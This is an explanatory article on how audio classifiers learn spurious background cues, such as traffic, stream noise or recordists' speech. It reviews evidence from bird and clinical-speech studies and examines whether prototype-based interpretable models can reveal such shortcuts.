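# Using interpretable models to detect spurious features such as traffic noise or speech in audio classifiers

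## How an audio classifier works and how it can learn the wrong sound

An audio classifier is a program that labels the sounds in a recording, such as a siren, a cough or the call of a particular bird species. Ecologists leave recorders running in forests and wetlands, and use classifiers to find the birds because there is more audio than anyone has time to play back. Classifiers learn from recordings that people have already labelled.

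In a hypothetical collection, volunteers have recorded one bird species mostly beside a road and other species mostly in quieter places. Nearly all the recordings labelled with the roadside species contain both its call, which is the target sound that the label refers to, and traffic noise. A classifier trained on this collection can get the label right by detecting either sound. *Satellite Tracking and Citizen Science Provide Complementary Insights* notes that birdwatching often concentrates in densely populated or accessible areas, and *Two decades of Landsat images reveal spatial and temporal dynamics of invasion* treats roadside surveys as a major source of bias in species records. Both papers deal with where people report species, not with sound, so they show only that the example is plausible.

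### From waveform to score

Suppose a classifier receives a five-second clip of the roadside bird. This example uses the settings of a model covering 9,734 bird species from *AudioProtoPNet* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2024).

The five-second clip starts as a waveform, a row of 160,000 numbers (32,000 per second) that give the air pressure at the microphone from one instant to the next. Software cuts this row into short overlapping windows, measures how much energy each window has at each frequency, and sets the measurements side by side to make a spectrogram. This is a picture of the sound with time on one axis, frequency on the other and intensity as brightness. Each window here lasts 64 milliseconds and begins 8 milliseconds after the one before, and the software sorts the energy into 256 frequency bands, so the picture has 256 rows and roughly 625 columns. A whistled note appears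 as a thin bright line, and traffic appears as a smear along the bottom, where the low frequencies are.

Most bird-sound research then treats the spectrogram much like a photograph and feeds it to a neural network designed for images, as *BirdSet* (Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues, 2024) describes. The larger part of that network, the backbone, passes small filters over the spectrogram that respond to simple patterns such as an edge or a rising line, then further filters that respond to combinations of those patterns. It produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a recording or a region of it. Training, rather than a person, determines what each number stands for, and regions with similar patterns tend to get similar lists. A conventional classifier then averages the lists for all the regions into one list for the whole clip.

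The last step turns that list into a score for each class, which here is a species. For each species, the network multiplies every number in the embedding by a weight specific to that species, adds up the products and adds a constant. The total, z, can be any number, so the network applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to convert it to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Each species gets its own sigmoid because several may call in the same five seconds. In this setup, called multi-label classification, the scores don't have to add up to 1, so a clip from the dawn chorus can score 0.9 for both robin and wren.

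Training adjusts the weights, in the backbone as well as the last layer, so that scores rise towards 1 for the labels a clip carries and fall towards 0 for the others. Nothing in this procedure specifies which sound should raise the score. Imagine that one number in the embedding, k, is 1 when the roadside bird calls and 0 otherwise, and that another, t, is 1 when there is traffic. Training might arrive at

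z = −3 + k + 5t

With these weights, the bird calling beside the road gets a total of 3 and a score of 0.95. A lorry with no bird nearby gets 0.88. The same bird calling in a quiet wood gets 0.12.

Traffic is a spurious feature here because it predicts the label in the collected data but has no stable connection with the target sound. A rule that uses it is a shortcut, and shortcut learning is the term for learning such rules. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a general tendency of neural networks to favour the cue that is simplest to fit when several predict the label. Its examples are from images, where the cue may be a background texture or a watermark. In audio, a steady traffic rumble that fills the whole clip is plausibly simpler to fit than a half-second call that comes in several variants.

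### Why a good test score does not rule out a shortcut

Developers normally test a classifier on clips they held back from training. If those clips come from the same collection as the training clips, they were recorded at the same roadside. The table gives invented counts for a classifier that responds only to traffic, and so reports the roadside bird whenever a vehicle is audible.

| Test clips | Bird and traffic | Bird, no traffic | Traffic, no bird | Neither | Bird clips found | Clips classified correctly |
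|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 180 | 20 | 40 | 760 | 180 of 200 | 940 of 1,000 (94%) |
| Quiet wood | 0 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 0 of 100 | 400 of 500 (80%) |

A second classifier might recognise the call itself but miss one bird in ten and raise a false alarm on one in twenty of the other clips. On the first row, it would match the traffic classifier, finding 180 of 200 birds, raising 40 false alarms and scoring 94%, so this test can't be used to distinguish them. In the wood, the second classifier would still find about 90 of the 100 birds, while the traffic classifier would find none. Overall accuracy understates the failure even there, because the traffic classifier is right about all 400 clips without a bird.

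The usual name for this problem, Clever Hans, comes from a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in Berlin around 1900 by tapping out answers with his hoof. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he was right about 90 percent of the time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions to which they themselves did not know the answer. Hans failed, because he had been reading the questioner's posture. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the name to machine learning. Its best-known example is an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. In music research, *The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) calls a system a "horse" if it appears to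 solve a problem that it does not solve.

Pfungst removed the cue and left the task unchanged. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did much the same with sound in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They trained a five-class classifier on bird clips that all contained wind, a pairing the other four classes did not have. Its recall (the average of the share of bird clips it found and the share of other clips it correctly did not label as birds) was 0.889 on test clips of birds with wind. It was 0.713 on birds without wind, with the clips of the other classes unchanged. The shortcut may not explain all of that drop, because a classifier trained on birds without wind also did better on the windy clips (0.845 against 0.762), so those clips may just have been easier. Liquid sounds paired with women's speech gave clearer evidence of a shortcut.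 The classifier trained without speech scored 0.829 on both test sets, while the one trained with speech fell from 0.847 on clips with speech to 0.579 on clips without it. There was no drop for dogs paired with ticking clocks, so a correlation in the training data does not always become a shortcut.

Bolaños and colleagues built their correlations on purpose, but *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an unplanned one in the Pitt corpus, a widely used set of recordings in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. Liu, Feng and colleagues trained a network on only the silences in these recordings, and it separated patients from healthy speakers with 98.9% accuracy. The same method reached 57.3% on the silences of a comparable Mandarin dataset, not far above guessing. After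 the researchers filtered steady noise out of the Pitt recordings and evened out the volume, accuracy on the silences fell to 63.1%. They attribute the high accuracy to background noise and other recording conditions.

A network trained on silence proves only that the background contains enough information to predict the diagnosis, not that a network trained on speech would use it. Another of their experiments comes closer to showing that it would. A network trained only on the subjects' speech still matched the subject's diagnosis 83.1% of the time when given the interviewer's voice from the same sessions.

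Measured accuracy also depends on how developers divide a collection into training and test sets. In a study of savanna recordings, *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.70 when short frames were assigned to the two sets at random, and 0.41 when all frames from one recording stayed in the same set. The random split puts the same background, and often the same individual bird, in both sets. Keeping recordings whole prevents this overlap, but it would not help with the roadside bird, because other recordings of that bird also contain road noise.

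Scores do fall on new recordings in real projects, though the reasons are hard to separate. In *Tackling Domain Shift in Bird Audio Classification via Transfer Learning*, Sydorskyi and Gonçalves describe the system that came second in BirdCLEF+ 2025, an annual competition in recognising animal sounds. They measured performance by ROC AUC, which is roughly the chance that a clip containing a species scores higher for it than a clip without it. One of their baseline models scored 0.978 on held-back training data and between 0.84 and 0.87 on new recordings from Colombia. Shortcuts may account for some of that gap, but so may the different microphones, the different mix of species and the larger number of animals calling at once. The two scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

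### Why audio is prone to shortcuts

The pressure waves from a bird and a lorry add together, and the microphone records only their sum, whereas a bird in a photograph hides whatever is behind it. A spectrogram partly separates the two sounds, since most of the lorry's rumble is lower than most birdsong, but they overlap in the picture wherever they share a frequency at the same moment.

*SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) studies the problem separately in audio because sounds add together in this way. The study mixed target sounds with unrelated backgrounds that were 8 decibels quieter, and tested whether models could recognise a class from five labelled examples. One test used Qwen2-Audio-7B, a large pretrained audio model, as the backbone and assigned each clip to the class with the nearest average embedding. Accuracy was 94.7% when the new clips had the same backgrounds as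 the examples and 85.0% when the backgrounds changed, so a large backbone does not prevent the problem by itself. The decision rule made a large difference, however, and the same backbone lost only 1.5 points with a rule that also takes into account how the new clips resemble one another.

Labels add to the problem because one label usually covers a whole file. Much of the training data for bird classifiers comes from xeno-canto, a website where anyone can upload recordings. It held more than 870,000 of them by June 2024, according to *Birds combined calls more than 11 million years ago*. The label names the species but normally doesn't give the times of the calls. Sydorskyi and Gonçalves point out that a file may run for several minutes while the bird calls for only a few seconds. They listened to recordings of rare species and found some in which a human or computer-generated voice, announcing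 details such as the species, place and microphone, took up more than 90% of the file. A random five-second clip from such a file will probably contain speech and no bird, but it will still be labelled with the bird's name. A model trained on such clips learns to score that species higher when a recording contains a human voice. Yet when Sydorskyi and Gonçalves removed these passages, along with the silences, their models got worse. They could not say why, but suggest that they may have cut real calls too, or that some mislabelled audio kept the models from fitting a handful of recordings too closely.

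Many developers first run a detector that picks out the parts of a recording that contain calls. This should remove most clips that contain only speech, but it doesn't remove traffic noise that overlaps with a call.

Sometimes making more recordings wouldn't help either. Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic acoustic identification of individual animals*, wanted to tell individual birds of one species apart by voice. A territorial bird sings in its own territory, so almost every recording of its voice also contains the sounds of that place, and fieldworkers can't get it to sing somewhere else.

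### Looking inside the model

If the test score can't reveal a shortcut, one option is to examine how the model reaches its decisions. Post-hoc methods explain a model after training when it was not designed to be interpretable, often by fitting a simpler model that approximates it around a single decision. Heinrich and colleagues warn that this approximation may misrepresent what the network computed. In a model built to be interpretable, the explanation is part of the computation that produces the score. AudioProtoPNet, for example, compares each clip with learned exemplars, called prototypes, which people can view as spectrograms and play as sound.

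Someone might therefore be able to detect a traffic shortcut in such a model by playing the training clips closest to each of the roadside bird's exemplars and hearing cars. Heinrich and colleagues found a prototype of roughly this kind. It was one of five for the Yellow-rumped Warbler, and its closest training clips matched it mainly in patches of noise. But a noisy exemplar might have little effect on the score, and an exemplar that looks like a clean call might still respond to traffic noise in the background. Can a person discover that a model relies on the wrong sound by inspecting its learned exemplars?

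## When background sound counts as a spurious feature

A classifier can have good reason to respond to some background sounds, so whether a noisy exemplar points to a fault depends on what the noise is. *American Dipper* (Rose, 2021), from the Macaulay Library's archive of wildlife recordings, is a recording of a dipper singing in California. The recordist's notes mention a Steller's Jay and a fast-flowing stream in the background. The stream may drown out part of the song, but it is also a clue to the species, since dippers live along streams. A classifier ought to recognise the jay too, although the archive lists the recording under the dipper.

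Like the roadside traffic, a background sound is a spurious feature if it predicts the label without a stable connection to the target sound. Anyone with the data can check whether it predicts the label by counting. Write Y = 1 for a clip that contains the species and B = 1 for a clip that contains the background sound. The sound predicts the label if

P(Y = 1 | B = 1) ≠ P(Y = 1 | B = 0)

In the invented counts for the roadside bird, the bird appears in 180 of the 220 clips with traffic (82%) and in 20 of the 780 clips without traffic (3%).

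The connection is stable only if the percentages stay roughly the same in the places and years where people will use the classifier. Counting can't establish this, because it depends on recordings nobody has made yet. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses restaurant reviews to consider whether changing one feature changes the correct label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves a positive review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Similarly, adding a lorry to a clip doesn't change which birds are calling in it. When a feature can change without affecting the correct label, its correlation with the label often fails to carry over to new data. Eisenstein also argues that nobody can define spuriousness usefully without knowing the subject. For bird sound, that means knowing where a species lives and how people record it.

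### Noise that hides the target, and noise that belongs with it

Some noise only masks the target, making it harder to hear. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-Based Pedestrian Detection in the Presence of Vehicular Noise*, put recorders along a campus street in Atlanta and trained a classifier to detect people walking past. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on moments with pedestrians and on moments without) was 71.0% when no vehicle was present and 67.5% when one was. Masking alone could explain this drop. But traffic noise might also predict pedestrians, if there is less of both at night, so the same noise can both mask the target and predict the label.

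The same experiment shows why a false alarm doesn't prove that a classifier has learned a spurious feature. A classifier that Kim and colleagues trained on recordings from a courtyard without vehicles gave clips of cars an average pedestrian probability of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for the one trained on street recordings. The courtyard classifier can't have learned to associate cars with pedestrians, because its training data contained no cars. More likely, it made the error because it hadn't been trained to distinguish cars from pedestrians.

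Other background sounds have a lasting connection with the target. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night sky, which vary together because both follow the moon. A statistician would call this correlation spurious because neither causes the other, but it is reliable enough to use for prediction. The sound of running water is similarly lasting evidence of dippers, so it is better described as context than as a spurious feature, at least when the question is where dippers might live.

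Background sound can mislead a classifier meant to detect birdsong. *Sound Annotation Quick Start*, a guide for volunteers who label recordings for the bird identification app Merlin, describes a model that learned to report an American Dipper whenever there was a stream, because all the dipper recordings contained stream noise. The developers corrected this by marking stretches of those recordings as background without a bird.

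Nearly all dippers are near streams, but most streams have no dipper singing beside them at any given moment. A collection of bird recordings contains plenty of evidence for the first fact and hardly any for the second. If water is audible in 95% of dipper clips and 5% of all other clips, hearing it multiplies the odds of a dipper by 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05). But a recorder fixed to a riverbank picks up water in every clip, with or without a dipper, so the multiplier is 1 and the water carries no information about when the bird sings. Stream noise is therefore a spurious feature for that recorder, although it is useful context for mapping dipper habitat.

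The jay is a different problem, because the label is at fault. A jay's call should produce a high score for the jay, but if the clip is labelled only as a dipper, training pushes that score towards 0. Ghani (2025), in *Impact of transfer learning*, notes that labels in community collections may leave out species audible in the background. In the BirdCLEF+ 2025 training data, Sydorskyi and Gonçalves found background species listed for 4,958 recordings, all from xeno-canto. The competition's other two sources listed none, though their recordings presumably contain background birds too. An unlabelled bird can also become a spurious feature. If jays call in a large share of dipper recordings but rarely in others, a classifier can learn to report a dipper when it detects a jay.

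### Hard cases

Recordists often talk on their recordings. eBird, the website through which birdwatchers send sound files to the Macaulay Library, encourages them to add a spoken announcement, and the Macaulay Library's *Manage files and data* lists the species first among the things to announce. So a recording labeled "American Dipper" may well contain those words.

The spoken name predicts the label about as well as anything could, and it would go on doing so in new recordings from the same archive. It is still a spurious feature, because it matches the label only through the recordist, who chose the label and spoke the name. Unattended recorders in a forest don't capture anyone naming the species, so a classifier that depended on the name would miss birds there. On a phone, it could falsely report a dipper when someone asks a friend "was that a dipper?", and Merlin's guide mentions that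 people commonly talk while using the app. This example is hypothetical. The speech shortcut that Bolaños and colleagues created came from the presence of women's voices, and it is unclear whether any bird classifier has learned a particular word.

It is harder to decide whether a habitat sound is spurious when it is reliable in only one region. Suppose a marsh bird shares every marsh in one country with a loud species of frog, but lives in marshes without the frog across the border. Bell and Wang surveyed machine learning papers and found that researchers judge correlations by whether they are relevant to the task, whether they hold in new data, whether a person would use them and whether they do harm. These tests give different results for the frog's call. The call is irrelevant to the task because the bird doesn't make it, but an experienced birdwatcher would take a marsh full of frogs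 as a hint that the bird is there. The correlation holds in new data from the same country and fails across the border. Relying on it could do harm even in the first country if a disease killed the frogs and a survey then wrongly reported a collapse in the number of birds.

A background sound is a spurious feature if its connection to the target sound doesn't hold where people will use the classifier, so the answer depends on the region. The frog's call is useful context for mapping the bird's habitat within the country, but it is a spurious feature for a map of the whole continent. Even within the country, a classifier that reports the bird from the frog's call alone will be wrong every time the frog calls and the bird is silent.

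### Speech and site noise in public bird collections

Collins (2025), in *Application of Unsupervised Outlier Detection to Improve Bird Audio Dataset Labeling*, lists many sounds that xeno-canto recordings capture besides the target bird. They include frogs, dogs, wind, running water, cars, planes, trains and human voices, from deliberate announcements to children playing nearby. The site has a field for background species, but contributors don't always fill it in, and it doesn't show when those species call.

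Recordists keep some of this noise on purpose. eBird asks them to leave a few seconds of background before the first call, and not to erase insects or raindrops, because researchers use the archive for many purposes. eBird does allow them to cut out a passing vehicle that is louder than the bird and put one second of silence in the gap. If people make that edit more often for some species than for others, it could create another spurious feature, because a second of perfect silence will predict those species.

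These sounds are spurious features only if they occur more often with some labels than with others, and Collins's list doesn't include those counts. The dipper is one clear case. Another is probably the announcements that Sydorskyi and Gonçalves found by listening, which took up most of some rare species' files. Speech and site noise are common in public collections, but beyond these two cases, how often they correlate with a species is largely unknown.

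Automatic cleaning may not help with the worst cases. Collins tried it on recordings of 50 species from Southern California. The software discarded segments more than 5 decibels quieter than a recording's louder segments, on the assumption that the intended bird is usually among the loudest sounds. It then searched each species' clips for any that did not resemble the rest. Results varied widely by species. This method suits stray sounds, such as a dog that barks in two recordings out of two hundred. But when every dipper recording contains stream noise, that noise does not make a clip an outlier, so the software would tend to keep the noise most likely to become a shortcut.

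### Predicting the label is not the same as being used

A model relies on a feature when changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes its output. Two classifiers trained on the same roadside clips could differ in whether they rely on traffic, even though traffic predicts the label equally well for both. Using k for the call and t for traffic as before, one might compute z = −3 + k + 5t and the other z = −3 + 6k. Removing the traffic lowers z by 5 in the first classifier and doesn't change it in the second.

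Terminology varies. *Spawrious* (2023), a set of test images for studying the problem, uses "spurious" only for correlated features that the classifier treats as belonging to the class. By that definition, traffic would be spurious for the first roadside classifier but not for the second, and nobody could call it spurious before training a model. Separate terms for a fault in the data and a model's reliance on it seem more useful, because people can often find and fix the fault before training.

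In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) showed the difference with real models that detect fake speech. They planted a cue in the training data by altering every recording of one class, either the genuine or the fake speech. At test time they altered the other class instead, so a detector that relied on the cue would get worse. They measured the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects genuine speech as often as it accepts fakes. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

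When the cue was a change in loudness, the error of an older statistical model rose only from 7.9% to between 8.4% and 9.0%, while the error of the neural networks rose from 1.4% to between 21% and 24%. (The paper prints identical figures for its two neural networks, so one set may be a copying error.) The older model was more affected when Shim and colleagues replaced part of the silence between words with zeros. Its error rose to between 82% and 91%, far worse than guessing, while the networks' error was between 4% and 36%. Each cue was equally available to all the models, so inspecting the data would not have revealed which models would depend on it.

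### What silence reveals about clinical recordings

The best-known evidence on background noise in speech collections is the Pitt corpus result described earlier, in which Liu and colleagues detected Alzheimer's disease from silences alone. They used the transcript timings to find the silences and joined them together, which removed most of the information about how long people paused. This matters because hesitation can be a symptom. They also used only one recording per participant, so the network could not score well by recognising people from the training set.

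The result also holds for simpler classifiers. Liu and colleagues trained several on standard acoustic measurements of the silences, and the best reached 87.6%. None exceeded 55.5% on the silences of the Mandarin dataset. Two competitions had earlier released versions of the Pitt recordings with the noise reduced and the volume evened out. On silences from those versions, the network reached only 56.7% and 61.3%.

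However, all of these classifiers learned only from silence, so their results show a fault in the recordings, but not that a network trained on full recordings would rely on the background. Such a network also has the speech and might make little use of the background.

In the same study, a network trained on the original full recordings from the Pitt corpus reached 97.2%, and one trained on cleaned versions reached 82%. The same cleaning hardly changed the result on the Mandarin recordings (81% before, 80.7% after), so it doesn't seem to destroy useful speech. The network trained on the full Pitt recordings therefore probably got most of its extra 15 points from noise. This evidence is indirect, because the two networks were trained separately and the cleaning may damage speech more in noisier recordings.

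Jouaiti and Ma (*All I Hear is Noise?*, 2026) looked for the same fault in five other collections of clinical speech. For each collection, they trained one classifier on the first second of every recording, another on the parts where speech-detection software found no speech, and a third on the full audio. They did this with three ways of turning sound into numbers. The table gives the results for one of these, ComParE, a standard set of 6,373 acoustic measurements. The scores are weighted F1, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that the classifier finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right. The weighted score averages F1 over the classes according to their size.

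| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Speakers | First second | Silence | Full audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 128 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

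Jouaiti and Ma conclude that silence often did at least as well as full audio. This is true of 8 of the 15 comparisons across the three feature sets, but several of the 8 are weak evidence. Three come from UCLASS, where everyone stutters and the classifier had to identify the recording site, so the background was what it was meant to predict. These three comparisons do show that the acoustic features carry a good deal of information about the site.

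Another three come from TORGO. Jouaiti and Ma set aside about a fifth of the speakers for testing, which for TORGO means three people, and a classifier can easily separate so few by something unrelated to their health. The last two come from DAIC-WOZ, where only 66 of the 275 participants are depressed. A classifier that labelled everyone "not depressed" would score about 0.66 if the test speakers had the same mix. With the ComParE features, the scores for silence and full audio may therefore match because neither classifier learned much.

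MDVR-KCL is the clear exception. With ComParE features, the classifier scored 0.52 on silence and 0.87 on full audio. With embeddings from the speech network wav2vec 2.0, it scored 0.46 and 0.74. We would expect this pattern if the classifier were using speech. However, after Jouaiti and Ma filtered noise from the recordings, the ComParE score was higher for silence (0.87) than for full audio (0.73). With about seven people in the test set, chance is a likelier explanation for this reversal than a medical or acoustic cause.

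A low score from a classifier trained on silence wouldn't show that a collection is free of spurious background features. Eisenstein shows that two features can be useless individually but informative together. If half of all positive reviews and half of all negative ones contain "not", the word alone doesn't help predict whether a review is positive, yet it reverses the meaning of "great". Similarly, background noise might predict a diagnosis only in combination with something about the voice, such as how far it stands out from the noise. A classifier trained on silence couldn't detect that combination because its training data doesn't include the voice.

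Neurovoz may be the most interesting of the five because its published protocol states that everyone was recorded in the same environment with the same equipment. It has 112 speakers in two groups of similar size. With two of the three sets of features, a classifier using only the silence still scored within 0.01 of one using the full audio, but fell to roughly the level of guessing after noise filtering. The recording conditions may have differed in some way the protocol doesn't mention, or the "silence" may contain traces of the illness. Jouaiti and Ma set their detector to accept only sound it rated as very probably speech, so breaths and faint or slurred syllables could have been classified as silence.

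Scores from the first second of each recording need similarly careful interpretation. In TORGO and DAIC-WOZ, about 85% of recordings have no detectable speech in that second, so a good score suggests that the classifier used something other than the participant's voice. In Neurovoz, only 10% of recordings have no detectable speech in that second, and the classifier was mostly using speech.

Jouaiti and Ma also tested classifiers trained on the first second of recordings against full recordings, and got scores between 0.65 and 0.84. The cues these classifiers had learned were evidently present throughout the recordings. Jouaiti and Ma did not run the opposite experiment, which would give a classifier trained on full recordings only the background and so directly test whether it relies on the background. They acknowledge that their study neither identifies the source of the cues nor shows that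 the cues account for all of the performance.

### Clips from one recording in both training and test sets

Data leakage, where clips from one recording end up in both the training and test sets, can turn even a sound unrelated to any species into a spurious feature. For instance, a classifier can score well by matching the faint hum of a particular recorder, because clips with that hum have the same label in both sets.

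*A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* reports the 29-point accuracy gap, described earlier, between a random split and one that keeps recordings whole. The study is about savanna and zoo soundscapes, but the researchers ran this test on labelled calls of 24 kinds of bird and frog from Puerto Rico. They cut the audio into frames of 512 samples, each a small fraction of a second long, and described each frame with 13 numbers.

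They attribute the gap to frames from the same calls appearing in both sets, so it isn't a measure of background noise. The dataset has 1,216 calls in 1,132 recordings, barely more than one per recording, so keeping each recording in one set is almost the same as keeping each call in one set. The comparison therefore can't show whether a model memorised the background hum or the call itself. Leakage may also be less severe with clips of several seconds, since neighbouring clips differ more than neighbouring frames do.

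Developers can group the data more broadly. Sydorskyi and Gonçalves kept all of a recordist's files together, because one person often uploads several recordings made in a row, probably with the same microphone and in the same place.

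## What a learned exemplar is

Whether someone can hear traffic in a model's exemplars depends on what the exemplars are. Researchers use "prototype" for several different things, from an average that can't be played as audio to a patch of one recording.

To compare them, imagine a five-second clip of the roadside bird. A car rumbles at low frequencies throughout, the bird calls once after two seconds, and the recordist talks during the last two seconds. The label gives only the bird's name. Suppose that an embedding consists of just three numbers, one each for call, car and voice, so this clip's embedding is (1, 1, 1). Real embeddings are much longer, and nobody knows in advance what each number stands for.

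### An average of labelled clips

In few-shot learning, a classifier gets only a few labelled clips per class. The prototype for a class is usually the average of its clips' embeddings, and a new clip gets the label of the nearest prototype. The Qwen2-Audio test described earlier used this rule. If five labelled clips of the roadside bird all contain its call, four contain a car and one contains a voice, the prototype is (1, 0.8, 0.2).

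*Training neural audio classifiers with few data* (Pons et al., 2018) tested such prototypes on city sounds and on recordings of different kinds of places, with 1 to 100 labelled clips per class. Tests with only one or two clips per class were run 20 times on every division of the data, because the results can depend on which clips are chosen. If the only labelled clip is the one with the car and the voice, the prototype contains both in full.

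The 0.8 reveals the traffic only because each number in the example has a stated meaning. *Toward Interpretable Polyphonic Sound Event Detection with Attention Maps* (Zinemanas, Rocamora and colleagues, 2021) points out that Pons and colleagues' system can't turn its prototypes back into sound. Someone could play the five clips behind the average and notice the four cars, but that would be a check of the data, which doesn't require a model.

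### A whole clip, decoded into sound

Zinemanas and colleagues had already built APNet, a model whose prototypes people can listen to, and described it in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Automatic Sound Classification* (*Electronics*, April 2021). APNet contains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together. The encoder turns a spectrogram into an embedding, and the decoder turns the embedding back into a spectrogram.

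For city sounds, APNet's encoder takes a four-second clip, as a spectrogram of 84 time steps by 128 frequency bands, and produces a 21-by-32 grid with a list of numbers at each point. Each prototype is a grid of the same size, so it represents a whole clip. APNet is trained to predict the right labels, to rebuild each spectrogram accurately, and to keep every prototype close to some training clip and every training clip close to some prototype.

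To compare a clip with a prototype, APNet first works out a separate similarity for each frequency band f of the grid:

s(f) = exp(−Σ(e − p)²)

Here e and p are numbers at the same position in the clip's grid and the prototype's, and the sum covers all the numbers in that band at all time steps. A perfect match gives 1 and a poor one gives nearly 0. APNet then multiplies each s(f) by a weight h(f) and adds up the products. It learns a separate set of weights for each prototype, so the similarity to one prototype can depend mostly on high frequencies and the similarity to another on low ones. A last layer converts the similarities into a probability for each class.

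The formula compares the two clips moment by moment, so a call that comes a second later than the prototype's counts as a mismatch, while a steady rumble lines up with any other steady rumble. This may make background sound easier for a whole-clip prototype to match than a short call.

Zinemanas and colleagues tested APNet on ten classes of city sounds (UrbanSound8K), eight instruments including a singer (Medley-solos-DB) and 35 spoken words (Google Speech Commands). They report that it was about as accurate as three conventional networks on all three tasks. Its accuracy on the instruments was 65.8%, which rose to 68.2% after they deleted near-duplicate prototypes and trained it for another 20 rounds. They then deleted redundant numbers from the embedding and trained it for 20 more rounds, which brought the total gain to 3.3 points and put APNet 1.8 points ahead of the strongest conventional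 network. Some of the gain may have come from the extra training.

To play a prototype as sound, the researchers had to borrow position data from the closest training clip. The encoder shrinks its grid by keeping only the largest value in each block of four, and the decoder needs that value's original position in the block. A prototype has no such positions because it never passed through the encoder. Some of the fine detail that a listener hears may therefore come from the training clip. The web page *Medley-Solos-DB results* has sound samples for comparing APNet's instrument prototypes with real recordings and with prototypes from PECMAE, another model.

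APNet matches all the sounds in a clip at once. Suppose the clip with the call, the car and the voice is (1, 1, 1), and the three prototypes are a call with a car (1, 1, 0), a call with a voice (1, 0, 1), and a car with a voice (0, 1, 1). The clip's squared distance from each prototype is 1, so without frequency weights it is equally similar to all three, including the one without a bird. Someone who plays the first prototype hears a call in traffic but can't tell whether the call or the traffic produced the match.

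The frequency weights narrow this down. Zinemanas and colleagues describe a difficult clip labelled only as a siren, in which the siren is in the background and a woman yelling and an engine can also be heard. When they weighted all frequencies equally, the two closest prototypes were of children playing. With the learned weights, the two closest were sirens. This is a single clip chosen to illustrate the point, but it shows that a person needs to look at the weights as well as listen to the prototype. The loudest part of a prototype may not be the part that most affects the similarity. A jackhammer prototype had most of its energy at low frequencies but its largest weights at high ones, perhaps because engines and air conditioners are also loud at low frequencies. Similarly, a bird prototype could contain an obvious rumble that barely affects the similarity. However, the weights can't separate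 two sounds in the same frequency band, such as a voice and a low-pitched call.

A person also has to check how the last layer uses each prototype. In the model for city sounds, one dog-bark prototype had a strong connection to the label "children playing". Zinemanas and colleagues attributed this to the two sounding alike. But dogs and children are also often in the same parks, so the connection could be a shortcut based on the sounds occurring together. Listening to the prototype wouldn't show which explanation is right.

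Another way to make a prototype playable is to learn it directly as a spectrogram, which requires no decoder. Small networks adjust the prototype to fit each recording before the comparison. This design has worked well for identifying speakers and instruments. If a bird's prototype included traffic noise, the noise would be visible as a bright band along the bottom of the spectrogram, but the band wouldn't show how much the noise contributes to the match.

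### The closest real recording

In *Prototype Learning for Interpretable Respiratory Sound Analysis*, Ren, Nguyen and Nejdl (2022) showed people the real recording closest to each prototype instead of using a decoder. Their classifier labels breaths as normal, crackling, wheezing, or both. The data are 6,898 breathing cycles from 126 people, recorded with a microphone and three stethoscopes.

Some of the prototypes reduced a clip to one list of numbers, and others kept a grid of times and frequencies. The best version used a grid. Its score, the average of the percentages of normal and abnormal breaths it classified correctly, was 50.4%. A similar network without prototypes scored 49.6%, and a classifier that called every breath normal would score 50%. By this measure the model had learned very little, so its prototypes are weak evidence of what crackles or wheezes sound like.

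The closest recording also only approximates the prototype. The model still compares new clips with the original prototype, which may not closely match any recording a person is shown. And since the exemplar is a whole breathing cycle, it contains the sound of the device as well as the lungs. If doctors had used one stethoscope mostly on sick patients, its hiss could contribute to the match. Ren and colleagues don't report which devices made the closest recordings, though this would be easy to check.

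### A patch of a recording

ProtoPNet, an image model that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, tested on photographs of 200 bird species, has prototypes that stand for parts of an image. Its backbone turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each with its own embedding. A prototype is a single embedding of the same length, and there are ten for each species. The model compares each prototype with all 49 patches, using the squared distance d² between the two embeddings:

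similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The constant ε is tiny and keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. The 49 similarities form a similarity map, which software can enlarge and lay over the photograph as a heatmap. Only the highest of the 49 counts towards the score. In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the highest similarity was 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. These values correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. For each species, the last layer multiplies each prototype's highest similarity by a weight and adds up the products.

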